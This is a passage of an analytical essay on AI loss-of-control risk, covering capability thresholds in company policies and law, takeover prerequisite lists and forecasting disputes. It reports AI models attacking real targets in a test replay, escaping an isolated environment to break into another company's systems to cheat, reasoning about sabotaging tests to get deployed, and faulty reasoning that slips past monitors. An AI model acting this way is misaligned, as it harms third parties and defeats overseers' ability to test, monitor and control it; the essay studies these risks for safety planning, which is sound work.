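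Another possible explanation is that the model may have suspected, correctly, that the replays were simulations. It might have answered the direct questions based on the facts it was given, but acted on a suspicion that nobody would get hurt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because the people in the original incident were real and the model went ahead anyway.

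The reasoning also matters for oversight, because many developers rely on a second program to read a model's reasoning and flag bad intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident of its own, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look acceptable. RAND listed hiding from people as something an AI would need to do, but a system that sincerely produced bad excuses could get past some of the same safeguards without trying to hide anything.

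### Why test results mislead in both directions

All this evidence is harder to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. The February report quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during a test in which researchers had told it that high scores might have consequences: "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" A model that acts on such a thought will look less capable than it is. The Singapore Consensus mentions another case, in which Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being in a test so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how the model would really behave.

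A model may do things it would otherwise avoid if it takes real people for fictional ones, and it may behave unusually well if it suspects somebody is checking its morals. In the UK AISI replays, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never went through with the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. Its clean record is therefore hard to interpret. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since in one incident a model said so and was wrong.

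Tests also tend to miss a model's worst behaviour, so the worst they find is only a lower bound. The Singapore Consensus makes this point with the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company's evaluations reportedly missed that the model flattered users to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour. If testing can miss a common fault in a widely used product, it can also miss a rare one that appears only in special circumstances.

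Benchmarks can exaggerate ability too, because real work is messier than the tasks that are easy to score. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

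Epoch AI's standard was high, and many dangerous activities don't require work good enough for a research institute. A fraudster, for example, can send a thousand clumsy messages and profit from the few that succeed. The result is much more reassuring about plans that require good judgement throughout, such as gradually gaining power while under suspicion.

Longer tests could reduce some of this uncertainty, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out what it would cost to add 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people do each one, to establish how long it takes, would use

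2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is not much for an AI company, though it is a lot for many outside evaluators, and at the current rate of progress the new tasks might be useful for only a few months. Without tests that the best models fail, a list of necessary capabilities can no longer provide its main form of reassurance.

### How much of the verdict still stands

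The February claim that agents reliably fail on longer tasks is no longer true of the best models, at least for software. The claim that agents often cannot adapt to obstacles also looks too strong after the July incident. The panel had said that worrying behaviour appeared in rudimentary forms in specific laboratory settings. The incident began as a test, but its targets were real, and UK AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

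The panel had also observed that such attempts usually failed or were noticed, and this one both failed and was noticed. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

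The incident was still not a loss of control in the February report's sense, because regaining control took little time or effort. The conclusion that current systems can't cause a loss of control remains plausible, but it now depends more on their weak judgement, their poor reliability and the strength of human defences, and less on their inability to work alone for long. These grounds are less secure because defences vary a great deal from place to place and AI systems are becoming more reliable.

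There is little evidence for the later links in the chain that Sienicki and Sienicki set out for an extinction. The incident barely reached the first link, in which an AI-related hazard has real effects. Its effects did not spread, and people intervened successfully. None of these tests pitted an AI system against companies, police and governments all trying to remove it. None showed AI gaining decisive power over a country or maintaining its own machines without human workers, and there was no sign that the misbehaving agents had human deaths as a goal.

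The relevant evidence on the final steps to extinction, in which scattered survivors fail to recover and everyone dies, is still the kind RAND weighed, on nuclear winter, pandemics and climate. None of these tests adds to that evidence.

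## How hypothesised capabilities became thresholds in company rules and law

Since 2023 the biggest AI companies have decided in advance some of what they will do if a later model can cause a loss of control. They have made these decisions as if-then commitments, under which a company whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire. Companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, and he wanted to start a debate about where they should be.

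Many prerequisites would make useless tripwires. An AI that meant to talk people into helping it would need to write fluently, but a company that imposed its strictest security on every fluent model would have had to start years ago. Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If cheap ones are enough, companies should just adopt them.
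- Without those safeguards the damage could be very high. He looked for a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is concrete enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The third criterion excludes many capabilities, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that would remain after people respond. An AI's skill at fraud might not meet it, since banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

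He settled on six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising non-experts, and raising a moderately funded state programme to the level of the best experts. Two more concern cyberattacks, for which he thought the case was weaker. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

None of these thresholds was designed around extinction. The $10 billion figure is roughly the estimated cost of one computer attack in 2017. Karnofsky pictured AI systems working digitally, as a remote employee would, so his list could not have included RAND's requirement that an AI keep running without human maintainers.

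Karnofsky's most useful idea is probably the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that is practical to run. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change people's voting intentions more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing can. This is much closer to the danger than testing whether a model can get another AI to say a codeword. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no harder test could show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model had the capability. Tests that are easier to run can then measure skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of them would probably fail the limit eval too, because it lacks a necessary skill, and a list of necessary conditions is meant to be used in this way.

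### Which capabilities have thresholds

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI was still applying in August 2026. OpenAI's "High" level requires safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level also requires them during development.

| Capability | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical |
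| AI research | One threshold | High and Critical |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical |
| Sabotage by AI in sensitive roles | One threshold | No levels; related abilities under study |
| Autonomous replication | Dropped as a threshold | No levels; under study |
| Persuasion | None | Dropped in 2025 |

Google's April 2026 framework still covers persuasion, under the heading of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has dropped it. OpenAI's first framework had set its Critical level for persuasion at content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he didn't think that excused OpenAI from tracking it.

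OpenAI's rule for choosing categories favours abilities that lead directly to measurable harm. Persuasion, deception and replication mostly help an AI do something else harmful, but lists of takeover capabilities depend most on these supporting skills. A company can therefore use a sensible method for choosing thresholds and still end up with few that would detect an AI getting better at taking control.

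Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly fills this gap, because a model's ability to hide what it is doing counts towards crossing it. The threshold depends on access as well as skill, so a model could cross it without improving if the company gave it more responsibility.

### Automated AI research, from threat to decision

Karnofsky writes that the top AI research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each in 2024. An AI that could replace those people could run in enough copies to add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Both companies worry that if AI research were automated in this way, other dangers would arrive faster than people could deal with them.

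Turning this into a threshold has been awkward. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses it in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend looks likely to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold:

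one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

two normal years' progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic clarified this definition twice within five months. The February 2026 version could be read as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant a doubling of progress itself. In July it addressed a case in which other sources of progress fell by half and AI doubled what remained, leaving the overall pace unchanged (0.5 × 2 = 1). Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, although the company would then depend heavily on AI systems for its research and would have a lot to lose if they sabotaged it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

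A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. A lab moving three times as fast as before could have passed Anthropic's threshold while falling well short of OpenAI's for speed. This comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines.

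In February 2026, Anthropic had to apply an earlier version of its threshold to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) announced in its policy's update log that the model did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to set out the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. To avoid relying on its verdict alone, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

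The company handled this doubtful result well, because it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. It will probably need to do the same again. METR's estimate for October 2026 is almost exactly at the threshold, but it is uncertain and has a different baseline, so it is not enough to determine whether the company has crossed.

If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and the public version of its next risk report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions, it must have outside experts review the report. Crossing the threshold would not automatically require the company to stop.

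### Getting from a test result to a harm

Part of the difficulty is that a test measures a skill, whereas a threshold is supposed to mark a change in danger. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries to set out how one could lead to the other. He complains that people usually describe the risk of extinction from AI vaguely, without the steps that would lead there from current systems. His paper covers six catastrophic risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, and maps each as a hazard that leads to an event and then to consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

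A map of this kind shows where people could step in, including at points far from the AI company, but it has no probabilities, so it can't show how much a better test score raises the risk. Chin also separates harms in which an AI succeeds at something people don't want from harms in which it fails at something they do want. Capability thresholds suit the first kind, but an unreliable model running something important could cause a disaster without coming near any threshold.

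*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, considers what difference a test result makes. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. Actors start with different rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, equipment or a large audience, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The same model could therefore take a well-equipped laboratory to the gate while leaving a novice far below it.

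An evaluator using this approach must name the outcome, the actor and what the actor already has. The evaluator then reports which obstacle the model weakens, how much faster or easier the harm becomes, which physical and human barriers remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

CSIS gives a biology example of why the remaining barriers matter. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol of people with only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54 percent of the AI group would have. But in a separate trial, 153 people did practical work in a laboratory, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed several stages of it. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the models are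 now old, but anyone who had seen only the first study would have overestimated the danger.

Some company thresholds already name an actor, an obstacle and a point of comparison. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies when a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if only the AI models of 2023 existed. Thresholds for loss of control are harder to write this way because the actor is the AI itself, and its developer supplies many of the things it would need.

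### What OpenAI did at its Critical level

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat. CSIS treats this as an early case of dangerous capability combined with misalignment, since the models demonstrated many of the successive levels of cyber capability by themselves.

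Several AI safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Under its framework, OpenAI would halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

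Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further measures, which responded to the break-in as well as to Astra:

- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release
- an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run of that kind
- monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, with staff expected to pause any serious flagged activity that they could not clear within 30 minutes

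OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the company was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, and OpenAI released the model later that month. OpenAI (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI accepted delays and large costs. Whether the company kept its promise is harder to tell. Development of Astra slowed but did not stop completely, and the framework required a complete halt only until OpenAI had specified what a Critical standard meant. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had left the standard undefined. OpenAI ended up defining it when the model was finished or nearly finished, which was when the company had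 the strongest commercial reasons to conclude that the standard had been met.

### The model that OpenAI shelved for its conduct

OpenAI then withheld its next model for a different reason. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters reported the decision in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

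Within about a month, OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest capability level and held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. No list of capabilities would have led to the second decision, because the reported problem was the model's propensities.

The two decisions are more consistent than they first appear. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed that developers demand much stronger evidence of good behaviour from models capable of extreme harm. Under that approach, a model that crosses a capability threshold has to meet a higher standard of conduct, and a fault that would be tolerable in a weak model becomes a reason to withhold a strong one. OpenAI had moved in this direction in August, when it began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

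OpenAI has since published more about how its models behave. In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests among OpenAI's precautions for models used inside the company. But the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels are based on capability, and OpenAI has published no level for conduct. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI would hold a model to the same standard if a rival were about to overtake the company.

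### Vague thresholds and movable ones

Critics have two complaints about company thresholds. One is that the wording leaves too much room for interpretation. Karnofsky collected early examples, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's "significantly enabling a non-expert", and noted that the vagueness hardly mattered while models failed easy tests. A model that far from a threshold is below it on any reading. The wording starts to matter when models get close, which is also when the company has most to gain from interpreting it in its own favour.

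The other complaint is that companies can change their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that its revised framework left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The May 2025 version kept the principle, allowing Anthropic to release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the safeguards it needed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the unconditional commitment, two weeks after saying it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached its AI research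 threshold.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The policy's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself.

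Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances. If it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely situation, though Anthropic says it could still choose to pause.

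The argument about competition is serious, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. It is much less convincing as a defence of vague wording, because a company could describe exactly where the danger begins and admit that it will not stop there alone. Developers defend vagueness on other grounds. Karnofsky warned that companies waiting for thoroughly researched thresholds could wait for years while AI advanced, and he compared the early frameworks to building an aeroplane while flying it. Anthropic found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, so it now asks developers to make a strong argument for safety in whatever way suits the evidence. It acknowledges that one developer's strong argument may be another's weak one, and thinks that outside bodies with authority over every major developer would be the best judges.

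### Loss of control in law

Lawmakers have begun to provide some of that outside authority. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Both leave much of the detail to the companies.

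OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to try to satisfy both. The framework defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's control, or acts autonomously in ways that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. The definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it also covers failures that people could easily reverse.

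The legal threshold for harm is also far lower than the companies' own. It is set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a small fraction of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. Legal duties can therefore apply to risks well below a company's most serious thresholds, and much further below extinction.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A first-tier model can finish complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives people only in narrow situations where it is heavily prompted to. A second-tier model roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

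The third tier is hard to apply because a model whose misbehaviour monitors cannot catch may look exactly like a model that behaves well. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which helps a little. But OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

When OpenAI wrote for regulators, it brought back some capabilities it had demoted. One example of third-tier behaviour is acquiring resources and expanding despite active countermeasures, which is close to autonomous replication. OpenAI also included a section on harmful manipulation because the EU code requires it. However, the company has not yet set levels for this capability and thinks monitoring after release is the better remedy. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own approach to the most serious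 risks, so the legal document supplements its list.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest controls before release by requiring approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

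These proposals would address the complaint that companies can move their own thresholds. A rule binding every American developer would also weaken the argument about competition, at least within the country. The regulator would still have to decide which models were dangerous, using tests that the companies themselves find increasingly hard to interpret.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and argued for another kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Bostrom's superpowers were relative in much the same way. Such a limit would move as people and their defences improved, so whoever enforced it would have to keep measuring them as well as the AI.

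## Whether the lists help planners or mislead them

Anyone who wanted to limit AI "relative to people" would first have to decide which abilities to measure. The published lists include different abilities, partly because their authors had different disasters in mind.

| Exercise | Outcome | Where the list came from | Items | Claimed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Takeover | Reasoning about a superintelligence with opponents | Six superpowers | Neither necessary nor sufficient; one may lead to the rest |
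| Sotala, 2018 | At least ten million deaths | Lowering Bostrom's bar | Three crucial capabilities | One may be enough, depending on defences |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Irreversible change to the Earth, then extinction | Reasoning back from effects on the world | Three classes of capability | One may be enough |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment | Philosophical argument | Three properties | Loosely necessary |
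| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Tens of thousands of deaths, or similar harm | Expert judgement | Nine capabilities | Neither |
| RAND, 2025 | Extinction | Study of three routes | Four requirements | All necessary |
| TakeOverBench, 2026 | Takeover | Four scenarios built from the 2023 list | One to seven per scenario | Sufficient to make takeover possible |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control | Expert review | Seven capabilities | Neither |
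| Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026 | Extinction, collapse or disempowerment | Analysis of how safeguards fail | Five dimensions, for an AI acting on its own | Neither |

Every list except the last includes influence over people, though the name for it varies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors read each other's work and TakeOverBench took its items directly from Shevlane and colleagues. Still, it points to a gap in company rules, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for persuasion.

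The boldest claims in the last column are RAND's and TakeOverBench's, and both look overstated. An AI that had already taken control might not need all four of RAND's requirements, and TakeOverBench's scenarios leave out access and motive. A planner can use any of these lists to decide what to investigate, but none gives a level at which the danger begins.

### Whether anybody has to want people dead

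RAND's researchers thought extinction by their three routes would take so much sustained effort that someone would have to be trying to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk doesn't require hostility or an explicit intention to harm people. A system could do terrible damage because its designers specified its objective badly, or because it behaved unexpectedly in new conditions. It could also do such damage while working exactly as its designers intended, if a malicious person is using it.

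The two positions are closer than they sound. An AI that planned everyone's death as a step towards some other goal would meet RAND's requirement without malice. Sienicki and Sienicki's claim also covers collapse and disempowerment, which can happen without anyone planning to kill people. On extinction, they agree with RAND that something further would have to kill the survivors.

It remains disputed whether an unintended process could continue until the last isolated group was dead. Many accidents would stop early because they would destroy the factories and networks that kept them going. But machines that kept altering the atmosphere, as Critch and Krueger imagine, could kill even groups that nobody knew about. Tests of current AI systems can't show which outcome is more likely.

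If RAND is right, people could prevent extinction through the routes it describes by detecting and blocking that intention, whether in an AI or a person. But a safety programme that looked only for hostile aims would miss some of the danger if RAND is wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki prefer to ask what objective a system is pursuing, which actions are open to it, and whether people could step in. Those questions are worth asking whichever view is right, since a hostile system also needs some way to act.

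### What planners gain

A list helps mainly by turning a general fear into something people can study. Researchers built tests of replication and deception because people had argued that these abilities mattered. Planners can also use a list to see where a barrier would help and which changes warrant an early warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest going further and estimating how well the barriers themselves work. Experiments can't measure the probability that AI causes extinction, but they can measure how often people notice a particular dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then manage to stop it:

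P(stopped) = P(noticed in time) × P(stopped, given noticed in time)

Suppose people notice 60 percent of attempts in time and stop 90 percent of those, or 54 percent of all attempts. A response that never failed would raise the total only to 60 percent, while noticing 90 percent of attempts would raise it to 81 percent, so they should spend their money on detection. Detection was also the weak point in the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, when the alert came three days after the behaviour began.

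These measurements have limits. Detecting an attack helps only if there is still time to respond, and people may ignore a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. Recovery from a local incident is also weak evidence that the world could recover from a global one.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the broader problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

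The two quantities have no common scale, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. The paper favors separate checks for each kind of failure, because improvements elsewhere could raise an overall score even if one system remained badly protected. The formula is mainly a reminder that a list of AI abilities covers only half of what a planner needs to know.

Some measures that come out of these exercises, such as the better pandemic surveillance RAND calls for, are useful whether or not the AI threat is real. This is only a modest argument for the lists, because governments already had reasons to watch for pandemics. The lists matter more for measures that nobody would otherwise take, such as testing whether an AI will tamper with the systems that monitor it.

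Extinction from AI can be worth examining even if planners think it unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle justifies examining the risk, but how much a government should then spend depends on the evidence and on what else the money could do.

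### Would test results change anyone's mind?

A list would be especially useful if it named results that both sceptics and worried experts would accept as evidence. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such results. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

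Over eight weeks, the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

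| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

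The debate itself did little to change participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI that could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points:

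(22.7 − 21.48) / 22.7 ≈ 5 percent

That is a small effect for one of the best questions they found, but it averages over both possible answers, and a particular answer could change one person's estimate more. The researchers illustrate a reasonably informative crux with a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and thinks the event in question has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic moves to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, to 0.41 percent. The higher figure is more than triple the original estimate, which is a substantial change, but it is still far below the concerned group's estimates.

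The two groups also wanted mostly different evidence. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. Neither group thought near-term economic effects or progress in many ordinary AI capabilities would change their estimates much. Better benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to settle the argument, even if they are good reasons to improve safeguards.

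The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Capability tests mainly address how soon AI would surpass people. RAND's study addresses the difficulty of killing everyone, which suggests that research on human survival could inform this debate as much as another test of software skills.

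The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. Participants also predicted how they would react to future evidence, and they might react differently when it arrives. Even so, it should worry planners that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer have a threshold for replication, since evidence about replication was among the few things that both groups of participants said would matter to them.

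### Models that leave out the danger

Lists encourage people to study one piece of a disaster at a time, and the pieces may be too simple to show the danger. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates the problem with the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A rough model could test this claim, but only if the Moon moves in the model.

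They apply the same reasoning to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that nearly everything on Earth could be useful raw material, that people need their bodies and environment to survive, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would get around any restrictions. A model that could test this argument would have to meet several conditions:

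- Human interests can't just be labels. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" skips the difficulty of saying what harm is.
- The AI must be able to alter or take apart almost anything.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat crash in a racing game is not enough.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around its restrictions, such as using people who respond flexibly, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something its designers didn't know about.

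The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can work out the best strategy in it and prove the answer correct. Experts can do that for simple games, but those games leave out most of the conditions. Experiments with increasingly powerful AI would be more realistic, but they could create the danger they were meant to study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the processes behind extinction risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

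The rocket example is also a useful check on capability tests. In RepliBench, nobody hunts for the AI's copies, so the test resembles a model in which the Moon stays still.

Kovarik and colleagues say that each condition seems to add complexity, but they have not proved that every useful model would be too complicated to analyse. They allow that researchers might learn something by splitting the question into independent parts. A list of prerequisites is an attempt to do this, though it works less well if the parts depend on each other. Their argument also concerns an AI with unlimited ability to optimise, which may never exist.

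### Numbers and stories that sound too certain

Planners often want a single probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the items on a list seems to provide one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise such figures as "pseudo-quantification". Their objection applies to rare or unique events in systems that don't simply follow physical laws. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and insurers have records of millions of car accidents, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither a reliable theory nor a record of past cases.

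This is a good reason not to treat 3 percent as meaningfully different from 5 percent, but a weaker reason to refuse to estimate at all. A government that funds one precaution and not another has made a rough judgement about likelihood anyway, and writing the estimate down at least lets other people see and dispute the assumptions.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* offers another way to express the uncertainty ("p(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). It separates "belief", the support that the evidence gives a claim, from "plausibility", the extent to which the evidence leaves the claim open. If you know that one side of a six-sided die has a star and that three others might, your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one.

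The distinction between belief and plausibility suits prerequisite lists. If an AI failed a test of a capability that every route needs, a disaster would become less plausible. Evidence that a whole route worked would increase belief in a disaster. For extinction by AI, a planner might reasonably report low belief and much higher plausibility, whereas a single figure of 10 percent would hide the difference. The planner would still face a hard choice about how much weight to give a danger that nobody could rule out.

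Stories can mislead people more than numbers do. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make AI disasters easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. Psychologists have found that added detail can also make a prediction seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone.

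Takeover stories can have the same effect, since each convincing detail is another thing that has to happen. Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six steps is about the opposite error, a combined probability that is too low. The format could therefore mislead a planner who sees only a story or only a multiplied estimate. Asking for both, from people who haven't seen each other's answers, would at least show how much the format matters.

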